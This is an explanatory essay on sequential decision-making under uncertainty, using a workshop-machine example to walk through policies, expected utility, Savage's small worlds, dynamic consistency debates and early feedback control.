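# Decision-making under uncertainty as a closed loop of agent, system, observations and rewards

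## The parts of the loop and a worked example

In decision-making under uncertainty, an agent chooses actions without knowing everything that affects their results. Much of the work on this problem in economics, philosophy, statistics, engineering and computer science uses a small family of mathematical models. In the simplest models, the agent chooses once. In richer models, it acts, observes some of what follows, and acts again, so each action can depend on what came before. A doctor who orders a test before prescribing a drug faces a sequence of decisions like this. So does a cockpit collision-avoidance system, which tracks another aircraft from moment to moment and must sound an alert neither too late nor too often.

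### A single choice

A one-shot choice involves acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the options open to the agent. The states are conditions outside its control that affect the result, and exactly one of them holds. The act and the state together determine the outcome. The theory also assigns each outcome a utility, which measures how much the agent values it, and each state a probability, which measures how likely the agent thinks it is.

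Thoma's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* arranges these parts in a table with a row for each act and a column for each state, a layout that has been standard since Leonard Savage's work in 1954. Thoma's example is whether to spend a year sailing the Caribbean in a boat that may not be seaworthy. Staying at home has a utility of 100 in either state. Sailing has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probability of each state. If the two states are equally likely, sailing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. The usual rule, which rests on axioms about consistent preference, is to pick an act with the highest expected utility, so the sailor should go.

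This table doesn't include the option to sail for a month and come home if the hull is leaking, unless someone adds that whole plan as a third row.

A one-shot choice can still use some information. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, considers an agent that acts once, after receiving an observation whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. The agent may then choose a different act for each observation, as the sailor might after reading a surveyor's report. Simeone assumes throughout that the agent cannot alter the state or how observations arise from it, so the sailor cannot mend the hull or commission a better report.

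### The loop

The closed loop removes those limits. Schöbi and Chatzi, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, describe it for structural engineers as a cycle between an agent and a system. The agent takes an action, which changes the state of the system. It then receives a reward and an observation, and uses them to choose its next action. The cycle continues until the agent reaches a goal or its lifespan ends. Poole and Mackworth (2010), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.2*, note that in such a cycle later actions can depend on observations, and observations depend on earlier actions. Simeone's one-shot agent can base its action on observations, but its observations don't depend on earlier actions.

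The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example. Suppose a workshop owner has a machine that may have a hidden fault, and decides each morning what to do with it.

The agent is the decision-maker, in this example the owner, and is described by what it knows, what it prefers and how it chooses actions. The system is whatever the agent acts on and observes, in this case the machine. A state describes the system in enough detail that, together with the next action, it gives the probabilities of what follows. "Sound" or "faulty" fully describes this machine if, once we know which it is, its age and make don't affect what it does next. An observation is the signal the agent receives, which may reveal the state fully, partly (as with an alarm that sometimes fails to go off) or not at all.

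The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. For example, the owner idled the machine on Monday, inspected it on Tuesday and heard an alarm. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history or state, such as "run the machine unless the last inspection raised an alarm". A fixed plan is a list of actions that the agent chooses in advance and carries out whatever it observes, such as "run it on Monday and run it on Tuesday". Engineers call this open-loop control.

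Policies differ in how much of the history they use. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, defines a policy in general as a function of all past observations and actions plus the newest observation, and calls an agent memoryless if it uses only the newest observation. A memoryless owner who heard an alarm on Monday and left the machine idle on Tuesday would not take the alarm into account on Wednesday. No policy can use future observations. In *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, the agent's command at any time depends only on what it has perceived up to that time.

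A reward function assigns a number to each step, higher being better; for the owner, the number is the day's profit. A loss function, or cost function, is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that a reward of −20 is a loss of 20. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, which for the owner might be the week's profit. Often the sum includes a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today. If γ is the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the successive rewards, the return is

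r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a discount factor of γ = 0.99 makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight reason to reach the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets γ as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. When the agent knows how many steps there will be, γ can be 1, as it is in the machine example unless stated otherwise.

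Different fields use different terms for the parts of the loop. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards, call the system the environment. Control theorists call it the plant, and call the agent the controller. *Exact Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2019) lists many such equivalences, including "reward of a stage" (the opposite of its cost), "planning" (solving the problem with a known mathematical model) and "learning" (solving it without an explicit one). Most of these terms cause little confusion once the reader has the list, but "state" is more likely to mislead. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (Garrabé and Russo, 2022) uses it for what the decision-maker knows when it acts, including its probabilities for things it cannot see. In the definition above,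 the state is a fact about the system that the agent may not know.

### Knowledge and preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.2* (2019), Poole and Mackworth say that an agent's best action depends on its abilities, beliefs and preferences. The available actions determine its abilities, and the loop model represents its beliefs and preferences in separate parts.

The agent's knowledge has three parts: a prior, which gives the probability of each possible state before the agent has observed anything; a system model, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action; and an observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Together with a policy, these determine the probability of any sequence of states, actions and observations. That probability is the prior probability of the first state multiplied, at every step,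 by the probabilities of the action under the policy, the next state, and the resulting observation.

That product contains no reward. The agent's preferences matter only when it ranks policies, which it does by averaging the return over all the courses of events that each policy might produce. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which applies the loop model to checking AI systems that act on their own, makes the same division. Its reward function "encodes the objective of the decision maker", which can be financial return, user satisfaction, regulatory compliance or anything else measurable. Replacing one objective with another does not change the rest of the model.

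### The machine

The workshop's machine is faulty with probability 0.3. In each period the owner takes one of four actions. Running the machine earns 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is faulty. Idling earns nothing. Inspecting costs 1 and gives a signal, either alarm or no alarm, that is right 90% of the time whether the machine is sound or faulty. Repairing costs 12 and makes the machine sound from the next period on. Only repair changes the machine's condition.

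The example also assumes that the owner counts the earnings only at the end, and so learns nothing about the machine's condition from running it. In Schöbi and Chatzi's cycle, the agent does learn from its rewards. If the owner saw the earnings each day, a loss of 20 on the first day would reveal the fault, and running the machine would also serve as a perfect inspection.

Suppose first that there is a single period.

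| Action | If sound (0.7) | If faulty (0.3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Repair | −12 | −12 | −12 |

The owner should run the machine, which gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Inspecting or repairing it would be an expense with no benefit, because there is no later period in which to use the signal or the repaired machine.

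The decision is close, so a small change in either the owner's knowledge or the owner's preferences can reverse it. Running breaks even when the probability of a fault is one third. If that probability rises from 0.3 to 0.4, running is worth −2 and the owner should idle the machine. If the probability stays at 0.3 but the loss from a fault rises from 20 to 25, running is worth −0.5 and the owner should also idle it. The first change is to what the owner knows and the second is to what the owner cares about, but someone who saw only the idle machine could not tell which had happened.

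Averaging is a further assumption about what the agent wants. Simeone also considers a risk-averse agent, which judges an action by the utility it can count on with some high probability. If the owner wants 90% assurance, running counts as −20, since the machine earns 10 only 70% of the time. Idling counts as 0, so this owner idles, despite having the same beliefs and payoffs as the owner who averages and runs the machine. From here on, the owner averages.

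Now suppose the owner commits to a fixed plan for two periods. With four actions in each period, there are sixteen possible plans. The best is to run twice, which is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Repairing and then running is worth −12 + 10 = −2, because it takes at least two later periods of running to cover the repair. Inspecting and then running is worth −1 + 1 = 0, because the owner pays for a signal but doesn't act on it.

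A policy can make the second action depend on the signal. There are twenty-eight policies that do not randomise, compared with sixteen fixed plans. These twenty-eight include all the fixed plans, which are policies that ignore the signal, so the best policy can never be worse than the best fixed plan. Garrabé and Russo describe optimising over policies as looking for the best method of making decisions, whereas other approaches look for the best action.

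The best method here is to inspect, and then to run the machine only if no alarm sounds. With probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 the machine is sound and no alarm sounds, and the owner earns 10. With probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 it is faulty and the inspection misses the fault, and the owner loses 20. In the remaining 34% of cases the alarm sounds and the machine stands idle. After the cost of the inspection, the policy is worth

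−1 + 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 4.7.

That is 2.7 more than the best fixed plan, and the whole gain comes from letting the second action depend on the signal. If the owner inspects but ignores the signal, the total is 0 when the machine then runs and −1 when it idles, so the inspection by itself makes the owner poorer. Running after an alarm would contribute 0.07 × 10 from false alarms and −0.27 × 20 from true ones, or −4.7 together. Idling after an alarm avoids that loss and raises the total from 0 to 4.7. Of this improvement, 2 offsets the inspection (its fee of 1, plus the 1 that the owner would have expected from running the machine in the first period), which leaves 2.7.

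If the signal were right less than about 69% of the time, running twice would be better than inspecting. Running twice would also be better if the owner were impatient enough to have a discount factor below about 0.43, because the inspection costs money now and pays back a period later.

Murphy gives a starker example, in which observation is free. The agent moves up or down twice. Moving down first leads to a reward of 20 whatever it does next. Moving up first leads, with equal probability, to one of two states. In one, a second move up earns 30 and a move down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. If the agent must choose both moves in advance, any plan that starts with up has an expected reward of 15, so the best plan starts with down and earns 20. An agent that sees which state it has reached before moving again should start with up, and is certain to earn 30. As in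 the workshop, the chance to react later changes the best first action as well as the second.

Making a fixed plan and then revising it is therefore not enough. Murphy describes a popular technique called model predictive control, in which the agent works out the best fixed plan, carries out its first action, observes the result and plans again. Replanning at every step can reduce the harm of planning without feedback, but it doesn't help the workshop's owner. The best fixed plan is to run the machine twice, so the owner runs it on the first morning. On the second morning the owner plans again with no new information and runs it again, for the same expected total of 2.

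## One-shot choice and plans treated as single acts, from 1944

The workshop's owner gains 2.7 by choosing among policies instead of fixed plans. The owner could make that choice before the first morning and then carry out the chosen policy. A long sequence of decisions would then be a single choice among very many acts, and the theory of a single choice would cover it. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern treated games this way in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The book also contains the standard argument for ranking acts by their average utility.

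### Utility from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and an outcome may itself be a ticket for another lottery. The modern version of their result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory sets out, has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
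- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C and p are.

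Independence became a separate axiom only after 1944. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* cites 1949 work by Herman Rubin for the axiom.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The only functions that represent the same preferences in this way are those of the form au + b, for any positive a and any b, so u is unique except for its scale and zero point.

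The owner's utilities can be measured on a scale where the worst result (−20) has a utility of 0 and the best (10) has a utility of 1. The utility of earning nothing is then the probability of the best result at which the owner finds a lottery between the best and worst results exactly as good as earning nothing. If that probability is 2/3, idling, which earns nothing, has a utility of 0.667. Running the machine has an expected utility of 0.7, so the owner runs it. These utilities are the original rewards plus 20, divided by 30, and this change of scale doesn't alter the decision. A more cautious owner might require a probability of 0.8. Idling would then have a utility of 0.8, and this owner would leave the machine idle while still maximising expected utility.

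Most people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, including most of those who reject continuity because they think no chance of $10 could justify any risk of death. Independence has had more serious opponents. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay arguing for dropping it, treats the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial. Independence matters most when choices come in sequence, as the examples below show.

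The theorem assigns a utility to each complete outcome, which for a two-day plan is the result of both days together. Writing that utility as a sum of daily rewards requires another axiom, covered in a later section.

### Wald's decision functions

In papers from 1939 onwards and in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald treated statistics as a problem of choosing actions. The statistician doesn't know the true state and must choose an action after seeing data whose probabilities depend on that state. A loss function measures how bad each action is in each state, and a decision function specifies an action for every possible set of data. The risk of a decision function in a given state is its average loss over the data that state can produce.

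Suppose the owner has already paid for an inspection and has one day left, when the machine can run or stand idle. There are four decision functions. A negative risk is an average profit.

| Decision function | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty | Best if the probability of a fault is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | −10 | 20 | below 5% |
| Run unless the alarm sounds | −9 | 2 | 5% to 82% |
| Run only if the alarm sounds | −1 | 18 | never best |
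| Never run | 0 | 0 | above 82% |

Running only if the alarm sounds is worse than running unless it sounds, whether or not the machine is faulty, so the owner can rule out the first option without knowing how likely a fault is. Wald called a decision function admissible if no other function does at least as well in every state and better in some. The other three decision functions here are admissible, and each is best for some range of fault probabilities. Wald proved that, under broad conditions, every admissible decision function is the best one for some prior probabilities or is a limit of such functions.

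Wald didn't conclude that the statistician must have a prior. One of his rules, minimax, picks the decision function with the smallest worst-case risk, which in this table is never running. An owner who puts the probability of a fault at 0.3 would instead run unless the alarm sounds, and would make an average profit of 5.7, or 4.7 after the inspection fee.

Wald also let the statistician collect data in stages and decide after each observation whether to pay for another. The decision function is then a policy, chosen before any data arrive, that specifies when to stop observing and what to do afterwards.

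### Savage's acts

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1954) derives probabilities as well as utilities from the agent's preferences, rather than taking the probabilities as given. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. If the agent's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, they determine both a utility function and a single set of probabilities for the states. Under the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what those shared consequences are.

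Savage's best-known example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to look at it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. Using the saucer gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. The saucer serves the same purpose as the workshop's inspection. The act of using it also includes a small policy, which is to add the egg if it is good and otherwise leave it out.

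Savage considered the objection that one decision may lead to another. If the rotten egg spoils the omelette, the cook has to find something else for breakfast. Savage answered that the table lists too few acts. It should split "break into bowl" into several rows, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". With enough such rows, any chain of decisions becomes a single decision about a policy.

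The same method works for the workshop over two days, but each column must now include the result an inspection would give, whether or not the owner inspects.

| Policy | Sound, no alarm (0.63) | Sound, alarm (0.07) | Faulty, alarm (0.27) | Faulty, no alarm (0.03) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run twice | 20 | 20 | −40 | −40 | 2 |
| Repair, then run | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Inspect, then run unless the alarm sounds | 9 | −1 | −1 | −21 | 4.7 |
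| Inspect, then run only if the alarm sounds | −1 | 9 | −21 | −1 | −5.7 |

The third row has the value 4.7, as in the earlier calculation, so putting the loop into a table loses nothing, provided that the owner cares only about the total. But each column of Savage's table is a state that covers everything that would happen under each policy, whereas a state in the loop is the machine's condition on a given day.

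The table soon becomes very long. The two-day problem has 28 policies, because only an inspection produces a signal. If every action produced a signal, either alarm or no alarm, the owner would need one action for the first day and one for the second day after each possible signal. That makes three decision points with four options each, or 4³ = 64 policies. Over four days there would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision points and 4¹⁵ policies, about 1.07 billion. Even if only inspections produce signals, four days allow 756,028 policies.

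### Small worlds

Savage described this difficulty with two proverbs, using "Look before you leap" for choosing a policy in advance and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for leaving decisions until they arise. Taken to its limit, the first would require people to choose one policy for the rest of their lives, specified in every detail and taking into account every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

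Savage still based the theory on the principle "look before you leap", under which the agent chooses a complete plan before acting. Savage meant the agent to apply the theory to a "small world", a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions between states. Savage could give no complete rule for choosing a small world and left the choice to judgement and experience.

There is also a technical problem, which Savage worked out at length. A consequence in a small world, such as a profit of 10, is not final, because its value may depend on things that the small world leaves out. Suppose that when the machine is faulty the owner always has other bills to pay, so that money is worth twice as much. The owner thinks a fault has probability 0.3. Someone who inferred that probability from the owner's bets would arrive at

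(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.46.

A small world of this sort can satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still give the wrong probabilities. Savage called it a pseudo-microcosm. The probabilities are right only if the difference in value between consequences doesn't vary with the states in the small world. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but had no usable test for when they would be.

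Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, treats the restriction as essential to the theory. Savage's postulates require only that decisions be consistent with one another. On Binmore's reading, agents reach that consistency by imagining every piece of information they might receive, noting what they would then believe, and adjusting their first reactions until they all fit together. The axioms describe only the result of this process. An agent can complete the process only if it can examine every possibility in advance. In science or finance, where people cannot list the possibilities they may later have to consider, Binmore sees no reason why a rational agent should be limited to updating its original probabilities.

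Binmore also regards a game as a small world almost by definition, which is hard to reconcile with Savage's remark about chess. Savage seems to have in mind a limit on calculation, and Binmore a limit on what people can foresee. Chess has a complete list of positions and moves, but far too many for a player to examine, whereas a new kind of financial crisis may be a possibility that nobody has thought of. Faster calculation helps with the first problem, and with the owner's billion policies, but not with the second.

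Shafer (1986) takes the criticism further in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that people construct small worlds along with their probabilities and preferences. In this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares a real problem with that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The analogy is sometimes good, but for some problems another argument is better.

### A plan that the agent abandons

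Even in a small world, an agent may choose a policy and then fail to follow it. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a famous example, a pattern of choices that many people make but no utility function can reproduce. In the encyclopedia entry's version, one of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
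| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because B is certain, but prefer C to D, because both are risky and C has the larger prize. The last column contributes equally to both options in each pair, 0.66u($2,400) in the first and 0.66u($0) in the second, so it cancels out. Both choices then reduce to comparing 0.34u($2,400) with 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0). Preferring B to A requires the first quantity to be larger, but preferring C to D requires the second to be larger, so the two preferences are inconsistent. According to Binmore, Savage gave inconsistent answers when faced with the problem in Paris, then revised them until they were consistent.

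Now suppose the draw has two stages. The organiser first announces whether the ticket is above 34. If it is, the agent receives $2,400 in one version of the game and nothing in the other, and the game ends. Otherwise the agent chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and nothing with probability 1/34.

Before the announcement, the agent chooses between A and B in the version with the consolation prize, and between C and D in the version without it. An agent with the common preferences plans to take the certain money when there is a consolation prize and to gamble when there is none. Once the organiser announces a ticket of 34 or below, the consolation prize can no longer be won, and both versions offer the same options. An agent that considers only what can still happen will do the same thing in both, so it must abandon its plan in one of them.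 If it likes certainty, as the preference for B suggests, it will abandon the plan to gamble.

This can cost the agent money whichever ticket is drawn. Suppose the agent holds D and pays $1 to exchange it for C. If the ticket is 34 or below, the agent pays another $1 to exchange the gamble for $2,400, and ends with $2,398 instead of the $2,400 it would have received from D. If the ticket is above 34, the agent receives nothing, as it would have with D, and has lost the first $1.

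Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with such a tree. A naive chooser, like the agent that pays both dollars, assumes it can carry out any plan, starts on the one it likes best, and may change its mind on the way. A sophisticated chooser works out what it will want at the last decision and reasons backwards from there, which the next section treats as an algorithm. It knows it would take the certain money in the end, so it refuses to pay the first dollar and keeps D. But it might pay for a device that forced it to gamble. A resolute chooser buys C and then gambles because it planned to.

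### Changing tastes

The agent in Allais's problem keeps the same preferences, but its options look different once some of the uncertainty is resolved. Plans can also fail without any uncertainty. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied an agent that values a future date differently as it approaches.

Suppose the owner knows the machine is faulty and has three working days left, Monday to Wednesday. Repairing it on Monday costs 12 and allows two days of running, which earn 20. The owner gives today's money full weight and money on any later day half weight. On Sunday, both the cost and the earnings lie in the future, so the repair is worth 0.5 × (−12 + 20) = 4, and the owner plans to repair the machine. On Monday, the cost is immediate but the earnings are in the future, so the repair is worth −12 + 0.5 × 20 = −2, and the owner puts it off. A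 repair on Tuesday would leave only one day of earnings to cover the cost, so the owner never repairs the machine.

With a constant discount factor, the reversal disappears. If the factor is 0.9, the repair is worth −12 + 9 + 8.1 = 5.1 on Monday and 0.9 × 5.1 on Sunday. Moving a day closer multiplies every part of the plan by the same number, so it cannot turn a good plan into a bad one. Strotz showed that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay, only constant-rate discounting guarantees this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments in which people and other animals discount differently, preferring a large late reward to a small early one while both are distant but switching when the small one is close.

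Strotz, as quoted by Faria, wrote that a naive person with such preferences will find "himself continuously repudiating his past plans". Strotz described two remedies. One is to commit in advance, as Ulysses does when he has himself tied to the mast before he hears the sirens. On Sunday, the owner would pay up to 4 to make the repair unavoidable. The other remedy is sophisticated choice, which Strotz called consistent planning and which means choosing the best plan that one will actually follow. For an owner who cannot commit, that plan is to leave the machine idle, which leaves the owner 4 worse off by Sunday's standards.

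The welfare lost to such inconsistency depends on the problem. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, estimated this loss for consumers who divide their wealth between spending and risky investments. They used a model of preferences in which naive, sophisticated and resolute consumers generally make different choices. The difference between sophisticated and resolute choices reduced welfare by about 1% in some plausible settings, and by about 4% when consumers were much more willing to shift spending between dates. Kubler, Selden and Wei could construct cases with large losses, but doubted that these were realistic.

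### From consequences to expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond used the problem of abandoned plans to argue for expected utility in the 1970s and 1980s. In a recent version of the argument, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022), agents can face any finite decision tree and must avoid consequences they could have predicted they would regret.

The regret in question is over a mistake, not bad luck. In an example Hammond borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to pay $2,228.41 to have a radio included, since the difference seems trifling. He then realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car, so he sees the error without any uncertain event having to occur.

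A tree that begins with a chance event shows how independence follows. With probability p, the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise it receives C. Suppose it prefers B to A, and so picks B if it gets to choose. At the start, the tree offers two lotteries, "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C", and picking B later amounts to choosing the second. If the agent preferred the first lottery at the start, it would predictably end up with the one it liked less. To avoid this in every tree, it must prefer the lottery that contains B, as independence requires.

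Hammond proves that an agent can avoid predictable regret throughout every such tree if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. Adding continuity and some conditions on how consequences vary between states yields expected utility. The proof assumes that every chance event in the tree has a positive probability.

The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), replied by separating the assumptions behind this kind of argument. Faria's doctoral thesis, *Time, Hope, and Independence* (2016), sets out three of them. Dynamic consistency requires that the plans an agent accepts at the start are the ones it still accepts at each later point where they remain open. Separability requires the agent to choose at a later point as it would if the decision tree began there. Plan reduction requires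 the agent to rank a plan as it ranks the lottery of outcomes that the plan produces.

Together these three conditions imply independence, as the two-stage Allais game shows. Separability requires the agent to make the same choice after the announcement whether or not there was a consolation prize. Dynamic consistency requires its plans to match that choice, and plan reduction requires its preferences between lotteries to match its plans. So if it prefers B to A, it must prefer D to C.

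McClennen gave up separability. A resolute agent stays dynamically consistent by letting its earlier plan affect its later choices, so it can violate independence without paying to undo its own decisions. The economist Mark Machina made a similar case in 1989, using a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright, and after the toss she gives it to the winner. If she considered only what could still happen, she would prefer to toss again each time and would never hand over the treat.

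Machina's mother is plainly right to stop. But a defender of Hammond can say that she cares about fairness, and that "receives the treat after losing the toss" is a different outcome from "receives the treat after winning it". Described this way, her choice violates none of the axioms. The encyclopedia's entry raises the same point about resolute choice in general: if the agent values keeping to a plan, the outcomes should include that, and otherwise it is hard to see why it would act against its present preferences. However, this reply lets anyone explain away any violation by redescribing the outcomes, and then the axioms rule out nothing.

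The disagreement is about whether something that could have happened, but didn't, can be a reason for acting now. In Machina's example it can, because the losing child had a fair chance. Hammond's position seems stronger in the Allais game, where it is less clear why a prize that is no longer available should affect the choice between $2,400 and a gamble.

### Caring when uncertainty ends

An agent can also follow all its plans and still have preferences that a table of policies cannot represent. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gave axioms for an agent that cares about when it learns the result of a lottery, even if it cannot use the information.

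In their example, which Faria works through with numbers, the agent receives 5 now and either 0 or 10 later, depending on a coin toss. The toss happens either now or just before the second payment. The amounts, probabilities and payment dates are the same in both cases, so a table of acts would have two identical rows. Suppose the agent's utility for the two payments is the square root of their sum, and that at the first date the agent squares the expected utility of what is to come.

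If the toss comes later, the agent averages √5 ≈ 2.236 and √15 ≈ 3.873 to get 3.054, and squares the average to get 9.33. If the toss comes now, the agent knows which payment to expect before it squares, so it squares the two utilities separately to get 5 and 15, which average 10. It prefers the early toss because the average of two numbers' squares is larger than the square of their average, unless the numbers are equal. An agent that took a square root instead of squaring would prefer to wait, and one that left the expected utility unchanged would be indifferent.

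In the Kreps–Porteus model, the value of a position is a function of what the agent consumes now and the expected value of its next position. When that function is linear in the expected value, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) applied this way of valuing positions to sequences of decisions. Faria shows that the agent satisfies dynamic consistency and separability, since it can work backwards from the end of the tree. The agent violates plan reduction, because two plans with the same lottery of outcomes can differ in value.

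This differs from the workshop's inspection, which is worth paying for only because the owner can act on it. Faria's example of the opposite attitude is Anna, who is on holiday and has left her car in a car park without checking the price. She would rather not know yet, even though the bill will be the same whenever she looks.

Evidence is mixed on how common such preferences are. Kubler and colleagues report an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which about 40% of subjects didn't care about timing. They also report a calculation by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki that a widely used version of the model, with standard settings, implies consumers would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn everything early. That seems far too much for information with no practical use. Some people probably care about timing, but the model as economists usually apply it exaggerates how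 much.

### When one choice and many choices agree

An agent that maximises expected utility gets the same result whether it chooses a whole policy in advance or chooses each action after seeing the signal. After the first action, the value of what follows is the sum, over all signals, of each signal's probability times the expected utility of what the policy does next. The action after one signal doesn't affect the term for any other, so the agent can maximise each term separately, and the best policy contains the best action after every signal that can occur.

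In the workshop, an alarm sounds with probability 0.34, and the probability of a fault is then 0.27/0.34, or about 79%. Running would lose 13.8 on average, so the owner idles. With probability 0.66 there is no alarm, the probability of a fault falls to about 4.5%, and running earns 8.64 on average. The total is −1 + 0.34 × 0 + 0.66 × 8.64 = 4.7, the same as in the table of policies, but the owner found it by making one decision after each signal instead of comparing all the rows.

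This agreement depends on several conditions. The agent must have listed every signal and outcome in advance, and must remember what it has done and observed. Its preferences must satisfy independence, and it must rank complete outcomes the same way on every date, which for discounted rewards means a constant discount factor. It must care only about those outcomes, not separately about when it learns things or how many decisions it makes. It must also revise its probabilities by conditioning, which means ruling out the states that conflict with new information and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that an expected-utility maximiser that plans to revise its probabilities in any other way will, in some specially designed decision trees, choose a plan that is certain to do worse than another available plan.

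Even under these conditions, the two methods can differ on signals that have probability zero. A policy can give a bad instruction for such a signal and still have the highest expected utility, because the instruction doesn't affect the average. An agent that decides step by step doesn't have to follow that instruction if the signal arrives anyway.

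## Feedback and dynamic programming, 1948 to 1964

An agent that decides one step at a time can avoid comparing a billion policies, but it needs a way to judge whether an action that brings a reward now will leave it badly placed later. After the Second World War, control engineers were designing devices that corrected their own errors as they ran. Meanwhile, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, were learning to find the best action by working backwards from the last decision.

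### Feedback

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, took the word "feedback" from control engineering. A feedback device brings a motion closer to a desired pattern by measuring the difference between them and using that difference as a new input. Such devices were much older than the theory. *The Birth of Cybernetics* mentions household thermostats and the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines.

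Wiener's example is the steering engine of a ship. When the tiller is out of line with the wheel, it opens valves that let steam into the engine, which drives the tiller towards the right position. The valves close as it arrives. If friction holds the tiller back, more steam enters and the engine pushes harder. The designer doesn't need to know the friction in advance, and the ship steers in much the same way under a heavy load as under a light one.

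Feedback can also be too strong. Suppose a rudder is 8 degrees out of position and at each step the engine applies a correction of g times the current error. With g = 0.5, the error goes 8, 4, 2, 1. With g = 1.5, the rudder overshoots but settles: 8, −4, 2, −1. With g = 2.5, each overshoot is larger than the last: 8, −12, 18, −27. Delay makes the problem worse. With g = 1, the engine would normally correct the rudder in one step, but if each correction is based on the error one step earlier, the error goes 8, 8, 0, −8, −8, 0, 8 and never settles, which engineers call hunting.

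Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who worked together on aiming anti-aircraft guns, suspected that people control their movements in the same way. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth replied that this was a well-known condition called purpose tremor, often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Patients who cannot feel the position of their limbs have the opposite problem, and cannot pick up a pencil unless they watch their hand. Wiener took the tremor as significant confirmation. The match is striking because he and Bigelow had the theory before they asked about the symptoms, but matching symptoms doesn't show how the nerves compute the correction.

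### Scoring a whole trajectory

Wiener's definition includes a target but no way to compare two controllers that both reach it. For that, control theorists use a cost functional, which assigns a single number to an entire course of events. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, writes it in the form

J = φ(x_T) + L(x₀, u₀) + L(x₁, u₁) + … + L(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}),

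where x is the state of the plant, u is the control, L is the cost of one step and φ is a penalty on the final state. Apart from its sign, this is the return defined earlier.

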